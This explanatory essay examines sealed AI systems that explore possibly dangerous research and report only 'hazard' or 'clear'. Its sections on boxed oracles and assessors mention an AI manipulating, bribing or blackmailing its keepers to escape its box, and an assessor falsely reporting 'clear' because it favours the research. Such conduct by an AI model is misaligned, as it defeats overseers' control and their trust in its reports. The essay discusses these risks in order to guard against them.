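# Letting sealed AI scientist systems explore a research direction and report only whether it is dangerous

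## What the proposal is and what it would have to do

Some scientific findings are dangerous to possess. The standard example is a cheap and easy way to make a weapon of mass destruction, which nobody could take back once it was public. Researchers might well prefer not to make such a finding. But to give up a line of research for that reason, they must know that it leads to something dangerous, and the obvious way to find out is to do the research. A sealed preview is a proposed way around this problem. AI agents explore the research direction first, on computers designed to release only a verdict of "hazard" or "clear", or perhaps a coarse grade. People then decide whether to pursue the direction themselves, without having seen what the agents found.

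### Black balls and hazardous information

The best-known picture of the problem is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, so their present policy amounts to hoping that the urn holds no black one. Bostrom leaves open whether it does, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

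Bostrom's main illustration supposes that a nuclear bomb could be made with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the imagined case, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the knowledge he wants to contain. Bostrom thinks a government ban on nuclear physics would work little better, because the physicists shut out of their field would try to guess the reason and some would guess right.

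In this story, Szilard has already drawn the black ball. A preview would come earlier, when somebody suspects that a direction is dangerous but nobody has yet followed it to the end. In the original urn, nobody can tell a ball's colour at that point, since every colour comes as a surprise. Yet Bostrom also thinks that, although stopping technology in general is hopeless, it can make sense to forgo particular directions, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which would make weapons material cheaper to produce. That advice only works if people can tell something about a ball before drawing it, so he amends the urn by giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours. Someone who feels carefully then gets some warning.

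The astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, arguing that the right response to the urn is to look inside it, locate the black balls and leave them there. He would do this with a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" of strategy games, built using methods such as expert surveys, patent analysis and decision models. He compares the map to a good mechanic's mental image of a car, which summarises what each part does without the detail of the manufacturer's full documentation. Ćirković hopes to learn where the danger lies from this coarse knowledge, whereas a preview has sealed AI systems explore the research direction itself and report only whether it is dangerous.

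*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) helps specify what the sealed system has to keep in. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and it sorts these hazards by the form the information takes. Data hazards lie in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even a demonstration that something can be done may help imitators. Attention hazards can arise from facts already in print, because anyone bent on harm has many avenues to search, and a hint about which are potent shortens the search. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as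 a way of organising work.

A sealed system is mainly a defence against data hazards, meaning information detailed enough to let someone produce the dangerous result. Other kinds of information hazard can get out in a much shorter message. The single word "hazard" reveals that a dangerous result is possible, without revealing how to achieve it, and draws attention to the place where it can be found. A working preview facility might also be a template hazard, since a second group could copy the arrangement and leave out the seal.

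### A preview, step by step

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no paper that sets out the whole scheme, though one may exist elsewhere. The scheme's parts come from work with other purposes. One part is Ćirković's look into the urn. Another is the AI scientist system, a set of AI agents that carry out several stages of research themselves, built to speed up science. There are also safety modules that grade the work of such agents, and older proposals for powerful AI that may only answer questions through a very narrow channel. The last part is "structured transparency", which Bostrom describes in a discussion of surveillance. It gives a decision-maker only the specific information she legitimately needs and requires several independent parties to consent before it operates.

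A hypothetical research council in Szilard's altered world can illustrate how the parts would fit together. The council has nuclear physics on its list of fields to fund and is vaguely worried about the field.

The council starts by choosing a question, which is difficult because the question must guide the agents without revealing the dangerous idea. "Is nuclear physics dangerous?" is too vague to give them much to work with, while asking "Can a battery and a sheet of glass set off a chain reaction?" would put the dangerous idea in writing before the system is switched on. The council must also define what counts as a hazard. For his own hypothesis, Bostrom set the threshold at an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. A funding body would presumably want a far lower threshold. People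 can see everything at this stage because there are no findings yet.

Engineers then seal the system. They load the models, the software and a local copy of the scientific literature, and close every route by which a result could leave. The system needs the local copy because research agents do much of their work by searching for information and calling outside tools. The engineers know the equipment and probably the question, but they must not see the findings, even when a run crashes and somebody wants to read the error log.

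The agents then explore the research direction. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides research by agents into four stages: forming hypotheses from observations, planning and running experiments, analysing results, and synthesis and validation, which feeds back into new hypotheses. In the example, the agents would simulate arrangements of materials, drop the dead ends and follow up whatever released energy. This exploration produces the findings and, if the direction holds a black ball, probably also the recipe, which only machines hold at this point.

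Another AI model assesses what the agents found. *SciTrace* (2026) already describes a similar step, in which a safety module checks an AI scientist system's work at successive stages. At the experiment stage, the module checks the planned protocol and tools, with extra scrutiny if an earlier stage raised a warning. At the writing stage, it checks the draft paper for hazardous detail that a reader could act on. Each time, it returns a risk level, the categories of risk, a justification and a recommended action. The assessor in a preview could work in much the same way, except that only the risk level would be allowed to leave the system. The justification has to stay inside because it would describe the danger.

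The next step is release, in which a channel that can carry only one word, or one of a few grades, passes the verdict to the council. The council sees none of the findings. Other people see how the council responds, and can infer the verdict if, for example, nuclear physics abruptly loses its funding. After a "clear", human researchers take up the direction and repeat much of the agents' work, because those findings stay sealed too. A looser design could avoid this duplication by publishing the findings after every "clear", but if the assessor wrongly cleared a direction, dangerous findings would become public. A "hazard" verdict can lower the risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure, as Bostrom says of risk assessment in general.

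Finally, somebody has to dispose of the records: logs, data, drafts, the agents' stored memory, and any model altered by further training. Erasing everything destroys the recipe but also every means of checking the verdict later, while locking the records away preserves both. Good scientific practice strongly favors keeping them. Ross King, whose team built the early robot scientist Adam, argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that every claim by such a system should carry a machine-readable record of the hypothesis, the evidence, the experiments and the reasons for choosing them. In a preview, that record is the most dangerous item the staff have to handle, because it contains the recipe. They can guard or destroy it without reading it, but they still have custody of it.

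### What today's systems could contribute

Most research agents work alongside people who look at intermediate results and steer, but a preview has to run without those people. King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system links several research tasks, but people still select, approve and carry information from one task to the next. At level 3, it chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a question and a space of experiments that people defined beforehand. At level 4, it sets its own subsidiary questions across a broad domain, while people fix the goals, resources, limits and points of review. A level 2 system cannot run a preview, because the people in its loop would see the findings. Previewing a narrow question requires level 3, while previewing a whole research direction requires level 4 with the human review points removed.

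Sakana's AI Scientist is the existing system closest in form to what the proposal needs. It generates ideas in machine learning, writes the code, runs the computational experiments, analyses the results and produces a complete manuscript. The whole process runs on computers, as a preview requires. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in research, reports that some of its manuscripts passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. But King judges the system's insights largely incremental and closely tied to the code it starts from.

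Google's Co-Scientist is a team of biomedical research agents built on the company's Gemini models. The agents read the literature, generate and rank hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and suggest laboratory protocols. Jedlička reports that the system identified existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, some of which were effective in laboratory cultures. It also proposed a mechanism by which genetic elements move between bacteria, which a separate project led by humans confirmed. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a similar system for biology. Its makers say that it analysed hundreds of papers in about 30 minutes, which they estimate would take humans 294 hours. It also proposed two treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, and both gave encouraging results in laboratory tests. In each of these successes, though, scientists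 read the hypotheses and the evidence came from physical experiments, whereas a sealed system running only on computers would have no human readers and no physical experiments.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents ran hundreds of hours of real experiments on graphics processors without trouble. They produced some minor findings that interested the scientists who had worked on the same problems, but did not substantively answer the research questions. They also committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. This would be a problem in a preview, which could report "clear" either because the field was harmless or because the search had been abandoned. King judges that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. On this evidence, a preview built in 2026 could make a credible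 attempt at a bounded question, but a much less credible one at an entire field.

### Fields that fit inside a computer

How much a preview can settle depends heavily on the field. In some fields, computation is the whole experiment. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, can establish that a theorem follows without a human watching. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that automated discovery is trustworthy precisely when results are judged by a checker of this sort and not by the model itself. Jedlička cites AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines AI provers with Lean and has solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Software can be checked almost as well, since people can write tests that a program either passes or fails,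 although a test covers only what its writer thought of. Much AI research is also done entirely on computers, through training runs and evaluations, so a sealed system can run the real experiment rather than an imitation of it.

In chemistry and biology, work done by computation alone (in silico) only predicts what a molecule or an organism would do, and the prediction may be wrong. Ding and colleagues give two examples of how easily a system can misjudge its own results. The developers of ChemCrow, a language model equipped with chemistry tools, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it acted as its own evaluator. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny showed how far its claimed success depended on the way it had identified its products.

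A preview in a physical field can therefore rely on computer simulation alone, in which case its verdict is a forecast. Some forecasts will close off a harmless field, and others will miss a real danger because the simulation left out whatever caused it. Alternatively, the designers can put a robotic laboratory inside the seal to run the experiments. The verdict would be more reliable, but the sealed system would then contain a dangerous substance or organism as well as dangerous information, and a breach could release either.

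The boundary between the two kinds of field moves as better models let a preview cover more of a physical science. Determining a protein's structure used to take months or years, and AlphaFold can now predict it from the protein's sequence in minutes. Centaur, a model trained on the choices of more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, predicts human behaviour well enough that Jedlička thinks it points toward exploring experiments in silico before, or alongside, tests on people.

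The verdict is firmest in digital fields, which are also where a leaked finding does damage soonest, because working attack software can be used as soon as it is copied. A predicted pathogen would still require laboratory work before it could cause harm. Bostrom notes that some black balls might be difficult to use at first and require specialised equipment, so that several years pass before an average person could master them. Yet synthetic biology is one of the areas that worry him most, and it is where an in silico preview has the least evidence behind it.

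Even if the engineering works, people can disagree about where the dangerous knowledge ends up. The relocation objection is that the agents still make the dangerous discovery, only inside a machine instead of a laboratory, and Bostrom himself accepts that risk assessment can increase risk by generating information hazards. How much this matters depends partly on whether the agents need the recipe to reach a verdict. If dangerous directions have recognisable features, the agents could stop well short of the finding; if they don't, somebody or something has to produce it in order to judge it. A verdict of "hazard" may also give a capable reader most of what they wanted to know, if the question was narrow enough. And the council has to act on a verdict that comes with no reasons. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), in which language models investigate simulated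 worlds and another model judges their reports, warns that such judges may endorse unsupported findings and mislead later research. Unlike readers of those reports, the council could not check the findings behind a verdict.

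## The case for letting a sealed AI system look first

The argument for a preview starts with the fact that people cannot unlearn a dangerous discovery. A physicist who worked out how to set off Bostrom's imagined battery bomb would know it for life, even if her employer or politics changed, and nobody could check that she had kept quiet. She would also have ordinary reasons to talk. Her career depends on publishing, her colleagues ask what she is working on, and they would wonder why she had dropped a promising project without explanation. Most research also takes a team, so several people would probably share the secret from the start.

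Operators can control what an AI system reveals more tightly than what a human scientist reveals. Before a run, they can limit how much the system is able to output. If its only link to the outside carries a single word, "hazard" or "clear", it cannot send a recipe through that link. A scientist who promises to report only that word still remembers the rest and can break the promise. After the run, operators can also delete the logs, the drafts and the agents' stored memory, although people dispute how completely this removes a finding.

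Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt on AI applications that could help avert catastrophes, relies on the same contrast in a different setting. Some treaties fail because no party trusts the others to comply, and the essay suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that do not leak what they see. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches, similarly predicts that people will share sensitive information with secure AI intermediaries when they would not risk disclosing it more widely. In both cases, the AI system protects secrets that people already hold, whereas in a preview it would protect information that nobody knows yet.

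Without a preview, the research council from the earlier example can either abandon the direction on suspicion alone or fund the research openly. If one in fifty suspicious directions really hides a hazard, abandoning them all gives up 49 harmless lines of research to avoid one dangerous line. The council also never learns which was which, so it gets no better at judging which directions to suspect. If it funds the research openly, it keeps the benefits, but it may not learn of a hazard until everyone on the project already knows the dangerous finding. Supporters of a preview would say that it lets the council keep most of the 49 harmless lines without any person learning the dangerous finding.

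### Structured transparency

The idea behind this, releasing an answer without the material it rests on, is much older than AI. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" for any arrangement that enforces predetermined rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. A secret ballot publishes the count and hides each voter's choice. A bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

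Trask and colleagues trace most failures of such arrangements to three difficulties, all of which Szilard faces in Bostrom's story. The first is the copy problem, which is that whoever shares a piece of information loses technical control over its use. They think nobody can ever fully solve this, only limit the harm. The second is bundling. A driving licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also reveals everything else on the card. Szilard's warning to his colleagues would likewise reveal his secret. The third is recursive oversight, which arises because an overseer appointed to look at the secret on everyone's behalf could also misuse it. A preview would address the last two difficulties by having a machine look at the secret instead and output only a one-word verdict.

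Trask and colleagues also list what a good arrangement must provide, and the list works well as a specification for a preview. Input privacy means people can process information without seeing it, as the engineers running a preview would have to. Output privacy means the recipient cannot work out the information behind the output. Verification of the inputs and the processing gives the recipient grounds to trust the result. Flow governance determines who may change the rules, for instance whether a minister can order the staff to open the records. Privacy and verification conflict, because the easiest way to convince the council that a verdict is right is to show it the findings. Trask and colleagues hope cryptographic tools will ease this conflict.

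Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, proposes using AI to detect specific threats, such as bioterrorism or rogue AI, without mass surveillance. AI systems would search sensitive data for signs of these threats, while query filters, redaction and rate limits would restrict what the people in charge could learn. As with a sealed AI scientist, a machine would examine everything and people would hear only about the danger. Drexler accepts that reliability, computational complexity and trust are serious obstacles.

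However, Drexler and Trask and colleagues both write about controlling access to information that already exists, such as medical records, votes or signs of a plot. The sniffer dog detects a bomb that somebody else has built, whereas the agents in a preview might have to design the bomb before they could report it. Nothing in structured transparency shows that this is wise.

### Oracles with a short list of answers

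The one-word channel comes from research on oracles, AI systems that are only allowed to answer questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is an early paper on them. The main danger it describes, which differs from the council's main worry, is that a highly capable oracle in a perfect box could still affect the world through its answers, by manipulating, bribing or blackmailing its readers until they let it out.

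*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, receives the highest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one available output that would lead to its release. If it can choose freely, it will pick that output. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle can instead give only answers from a fixed list. To draw up the list, designers could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle answers a single question with yes or no.

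A one-word answer is too short to persuade a council to open the box, and in a preview it would also be too short to contain a recipe. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that short answers can add up. Even if five bits are safe, two oracles that each give five bits may together produce a dangerous ten-bit message. They therefore want each answer scored and settled before the next question is asked, with the oracle's reward depending on one answer at a time. A council that ran many previews on neighbouring questions would need a similar rule.

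The closest they come to a preview is asking an oracle which research project on a list, covering fields such as machine learning and biotechnology, is most likely to succeed. The oracle is rewarded for good answers, so somebody must be able to tell afterwards whether its answer was good. They suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Testing hazard warnings the same way would mean pursuing some directions the system had called dangerous and counting how many led to disaster, which no council could accept.

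Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, suits warnings better. With some small probability, the oracle's answer goes to an automatic scorer and no human reads it. The scorer later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Since it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this matters when people ask about future risks, because they want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. If the council hears "hazard" and stops, the disaster never comes, and a system scored on whether its predictions came true would be penalized for its most useful answer.

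Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. When investors saw it, the profit became 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction, so a company due to earn 6, with a published forecast of 6, earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to forecast what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions. A council deciding whether to enter a field wants the same kind of forecast, one of what would happen if it went ahead with no warning.

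Getting a training signal is again difficult. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. For a hazard question, somebody would have to pursue the research direction without being warned. Designers could train on directions whose outcomes people already know, but the most important hazards may be unlike any of those. These two designs provide a way to keep a preview's output narrow and to pose its question sensibly. However, they don't involve agents running experiments, and Armstrong and O'Rourke were trying to contain the AI rather than a discovery.

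### Scientist AI as the assessor

Scientist AI is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a machine that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In a preview, it would fit the role of assessor, while the similarly named AI scientist systems would do the exploring.

In *AI Scientists*, an early essay on the idea, Bengio models the system on a theoretical physicist who never does an experiment. The system reads the scientific record and produces many theories that fit it, each weighted by its probability. To estimate whether an action would cause major harm, it averages over those theories. Suppose a theory with 90 per cent of the weight predicts no harm from an experiment, and a theory with the other 10 per cent predicts a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The average is a 5 per cent chance of disaster, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory would predict no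 harm. Bengio would turn such an estimate into a verdict by rejecting any action whose probability of major harm exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by people.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops the design. Its world model generates causal theories, and its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. The system could help with research by proposing experiments that would best separate the competing theories. People would then perform or simulate those experiments and feed back the results. A Scientist AI would also act as a guardrail against dangerous experiments. It would estimate the probability that a proposal violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the proposal if that probability is too high.

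This is close to what the assessor in a preview must do. But Bengio and colleagues have people carry out the experiments and want every prediction open to detailed questioning, whereas a preview would keep people from seeing either the results or the reasons. Their guardrail also judges one action or answer at a time, while a council needs a judgement about a whole direction, including experiments nobody has thought of yet. A system capable enough to assess a danger could also help someone cause it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse a Scientist AI to design bioweapons.

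A council that sees no reasons depends heavily on the assessor's honesty. An assessor with a stake in the outcome could return "clear" because it favoured the research, and the council would have no findings to compare with the verdict. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this worry with two features of training meant to make the predictor disinterested. First, the training data separate "a source claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write rather than simply imitate it. If every textbook calls a field harmless, the data record only that the textbooks make this claim, and the predictor must still estimate whether it is true. Second, training rewards the predictor only for accounting for a fixed body of data, never for the consequences of its answers.

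They then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which in simplified form is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how well they score on the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand (both invented values), the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would need many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is modest because nothing in training pushes towards such a pattern. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, which it proposes to test by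 experiment.

For a preview, the most serious gap in the bound is that it covers harms that take many coordinated errors and leaves out honest mistakes. A single honest mistake would ruin a preview if it led the system to report "clear" for a direction that hides a black ball. The predictor also aims at the best estimate that the available data support, and Bengio and colleagues treat whether those data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards as a separate question. The data may well not contain enough when a hazard would surprise every expert.

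The promise of such a system, according to a summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That is a good property in an adviser whose confident answers people want to trust. If the system withheld knowledge of a danger during a preview, though, the preview would miss that hazard, so the council would have to treat anything short of a confident "clear" as a reason to stop.

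### Whether a predictor is also an agent

Critics doubt that predicting can be separated from acting as cleanly as the proposal requires. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, some means of acting on the world, and goals. They try to remove the goals and restrict the means to answering questions. Raymond D, a commenter on an online AI safety forum, calls it a stretch to say that a machine that generates hypotheses about the world has no awareness of its situation and no persistent goals. He argues that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to a goal could arise wherever its picture of the world failed to match reality, even if it had no hidden aims and every prediction was accurate. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design will have the same alignment failures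 as agentic AI.

An AI system's role depends on how it is used as well as how it is designed. A program built to grade chess moves is effectively playing chess if someone always plays the move it rates highest. Likewise, if a council always follows an AI assessor's verdicts, the assessor decides which research happens.

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper is better defended by how it is trained than by the claim that it doesn't act, since the paper itself says that agency comes in degrees. A system selected over long periods for the results it brings about in the world is likely to steer towards results. One trained only to fit fixed data has been under much less pressure to do so, even if people later act on its predictions. This makes the Scientist AI a more promising assessor than an ordinary agent, though it is not certain to be harmless.

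A predictor without goals does not help much with the rest of the sealed system. The systems that explore the research direction must plan, run experiments and follow up what they find, so they are agents. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he could have communicated better on this point, because he had concentrated on predictors without goals while people were demanding agents with goals. His short-term answer is to use the predictor to improve the monitors around untrusted agents. LawZero also describes a generator that does the creative work while a neutral estimator checks it. A preview could copy that layout, with research agents as the generator, but the 2026 safety argument does not extend to larger agentic systems built around the predictor.

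### A decision model with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows what these parts would have to achieve together. Suppose a direction hides a hazard with probability p = 0.02. Pursuing a harmless direction brings a benefit of B = 1, and if the direction is hazardous and the finding gets out, the loss is L = 200. The preview detects a real hazard with probability s = 0.9 and raises a false alarm about a harmless direction with probability f = 0.1. When it detects a hazard, the finding leaks from the sealed system with probability 0.02. The council pursues every direction reported as "clear" and drops every one reported as a "hazard", and the model counts every hazard pursued as a full loss.

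Open pursuit gains the benefit 98 per cent of the time and suffers the loss 2 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.98 − 4 = −3.02. Abstention is worth 0. The preview is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − s)L − p × s × leak probability × L

The first term is the benefit from harmless directions that the preview correctly clears. The second subtracts the harm from hazards that the preview wrongly clears and people then pursue, and the last subtracts the harm from hazards that the preview catches but fails to contain.

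| Policy | Benefit | Loss from hazards people pursue | Loss from leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open pursuit | 0.98 | 4 | 0 | −3.02 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preview | 0.882 | 0.4 | 0.072 | 0.41 |

On these numbers, the preview is the better option. Most of its remaining risk comes from hazards it misses, which contribute more than five times as much risk as leaks. A designer who can afford only one improvement should therefore choose better detection over a stronger seal.

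The margin isn't large, though. With everything else unchanged, the preview becomes worse than abstention once the leak probability exceeds about 13 per cent. Even if nothing ever leaks, it becomes worse than abstention once detection falls below about 78 per cent. In fields where the agents can only run simulations, we can't tell whether detection would be that high, because nobody knows how often a simulation would catch a new kind of hazard.

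The result depends just as much on p, the probability the council assigns to a hazard. If p is below roughly 0.06 per cent, open pursuit is best, because the good research lost to false alarms would outweigh the harm the preview prevented. If p is above roughly 3.7 per cent, abstention is best, because the preview would miss too many hazards. The preview is the best policy only between those values.

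Larger losses also favour abstention. Doubling the loss L to 400 lowers the preview's value to about −0.06. Under the model's current assumptions, just under 12 per cent of hazards escape, by mistake or by leak. If L were 20,000 and p stayed at 2 per cent, that share would have to fall below about 0.2 per cent for a preview to be worth running. The case for a preview is therefore much easier to make for a serious but bounded hazard than for Bostrom's black ball, unless the chance of a black ball is correspondingly small.

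### If others will explore anyway

So far, abstention has been worth 0, which assumes that if the council stays away, everyone does. A council can rarely count on that, because it cannot make its rivals abstain. Forethought observes that one group can often speed up a helpful application by itself, whereas delaying a harmful one more often needs consensus. Bengio similarly argues in his early essay that guidelines for safe AI would not stop malicious or careless people from building unsafe AI.

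Suppose another group will pursue the direction openly whatever the council does, and the whole world shares the benefits and losses. Abstention is now worth −3.02, the same as open pursuit, because the other group's work leads to the same outcomes. The preview is also worth −3.02 if nobody acts on the verdict, since the council would learn of any disaster early but not prevent it.

The preview is worth more if early warning helps. Suppose a correct "hazard" verdict gives people time to prepare, and preparation halves the loss (again an invented number) unless the finding leaks before they are ready. The preview is then worth about −1.26, well above abstention. It also remains better than abstention however likely a leak is, because the rival would have released the finding anyway and a leak only removes the head start. If the rival has an even chance of going ahead, the preview is better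 than abstention until the leak probability reaches about 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when there is no rival.

Forethought gives a reason why a head start could be valuable. When technology moves fast, a small gain in time may mean that a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. But halving the loss is a generous assumption when the warning is a single word. Nobody can design a vaccine or repair software from the word "hazard" alone. The council could restrict some materials, watch for similar work elsewhere and ask the rival to stop, probably without being able to explain why. To do more, defenders would need to know more of the finding, and every extra detail they receive weakens the seal.

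The argument is also open to abuse, because every group in a race can say that the others will go ahead anyway. If the council believes this too easily, it will preview directions that nobody else would have entered, and in those cases the original 13 per cent limit applies. Worse, the preview may create a rival where there was none, if a "hazard" verdict becomes known and prompts someone to search. If that search succeeds, it has to be counted in the model like a leak. With the original numbers, including the 2 per cent leak probability, a 12 per cent chance of such a successful search would be enough to cancel the preview's whole advantage over leaving the direction alone.

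## The objection that the dangerous knowledge only changes place

The decision model treats a finding inside the sealed system as harmless until it leaks, and critics can reject that assumption. Nobody had the recipe before the preview, but after a correct "hazard" verdict it probably exists in written and tested form, on machines whose location is known. The council hasn't read the recipe, but it has funded the discovery it feared. The objection is strongest when the alternative is to leave the direction alone, because then there would be no recipe to guard.

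A dangerous finding made inside a sealed system may also be worse than one that human researchers reach by accident. A scientist who discovers something dangerous by accident often has only part of it and may not recognize the danger. The agents in a preview look for the danger on purpose, pursue it until an assessor is convinced, and record the steps. On the decision model's invented numbers, a programme that previewed 1,000 suspicious directions would correctly flag about 18 hazards. Unless its operators erased the records, one archive would hold instructions for producing all of them, and a single theft could expose the whole set. Governments that created hazards in order to assess them have faced much the same complaint.

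### Danger in the understanding itself

The physicist Michael Nielsen gives a more general reason to take the objection seriously in two talks, *ASI existential risk* (2025) and *Which Future?* (2026). Both talks are about artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work), not previews, and in both he argues that a deep enough understanding of the world is inherently dual-use. Someone who understands a system well enough to improve it can very often use the same means to make it worse. Gene therapy, for example, needs viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system, so a model that can help design them contains knowledge an attacker could use. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen finds it hard to see how anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons.

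He admits that this is a heuristic. A nuclear bomb, for example, depends on a qualitative jump, the runaway chain reaction, rather than on a helpful use of physics being reversed. He considers it an empirical question about our universe whether deeper understanding brings more good than harm. He still concludes that safety work on particular AI systems misses the main problem, because the danger lies in what any sufficiently good system would learn. He compares such work to making matches safe. Societies deal with fire mostly through building materials, fire codes and surveillance, and he wants comparable protection outside the AI.

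By this reasoning, the seal around a preview restricts only one system. It may contain that system's copy of a finding, but anyone with a comparable machine can still discover the facts behind it. Nielsen opens his 2026 talk with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, which illustrates that physical facts hold whether or not anyone has worked them out. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing.

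If benefits and dangers come from the same understanding, as Nielsen argues, a broad field also won't sort neatly into "hazard" or "clear". An accurate preview of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, had one been possible, would have returned "hazard", and a council that stopped the research in response would have given up semiconductors too. After a preview of one process for enriching uranium, a council could have stopped that process and let the rest of physics continue. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to previewing whole fields than to previewing narrow questions.

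Supporters can also draw on his argument that technology, at least in its later stages, doesn't follow a fixed path. He reasons that there are so many possible designs that nobody will ever invent most of them, and that which ones people do invent depends on their ideas and institutions. A preview could be an institution that steers people away from a dangerous region of designs, although machines would have to explore that region first.

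### Whether an unread finding is knowledge

A defender might answer that a finding no person has read isn't knowledge, so a preview creates no dangerous knowledge. Many philosophers would accept that such a finding isn't knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which someone knows a proposition if it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. Zagzebski, in *What is Knowledge*, describes knowledge as a relation between a conscious subject and some portion of reality. Since a log file isn't a subject and has no beliefs, a sealed recipe isn't knowledge on these accounts unless the agents count as subjects, which is disputed.

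The philosopher Karl Popper took the opposite view. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968), he distinguishes physical objects and mental states from a "third world" of theories, problems and arguments. He argues that scientific knowledge belongs to this third world and doesn't need a knower. In one example, which closely resembles a preview, a computer produces and prints books of logarithms that are sent to libraries, but nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper holds that every figure is still objective knowledge. In his view, something is a book if somebody could understand it, even if nobody ever does.

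In *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, written in 1980, Haack (2019) argues that Popper was wrong to leave the knower out. She draws on Michael Polanyi, who held that scientific judgement is a skill that scientists learn by working alongside experienced colleagues and can never put fully into words. If Polanyi is right, a recipe on a disk contains less than an expert would know, because its reader still has to judge which results to trust and when an experiment has simply gone wrong. This gives the operators of a preview some reassurance, but less as AI systems become able to coach an unskilled reader. Nielsen expects superintelligence to greatly reduce the expertise that dangerous work requires.

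The council doesn't have to settle what the word "knowledge" means. Popper wasn't interested in whether he was entitled to use the word for his logarithms. His test, whether somebody could decipher the text, is more useful than the label, as long as the council also asks who that somebody might be. A recipe on an encrypted disk is practically out of reach if everyone has lost the key. But if an engineer can copy the disk and take it home, the recipe is a hazard even though she has never opened it. Even if no human has read the file by the day of the verdict, the risk depends on who might get hold of it afterwards and what they could do with it.

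### Born secret

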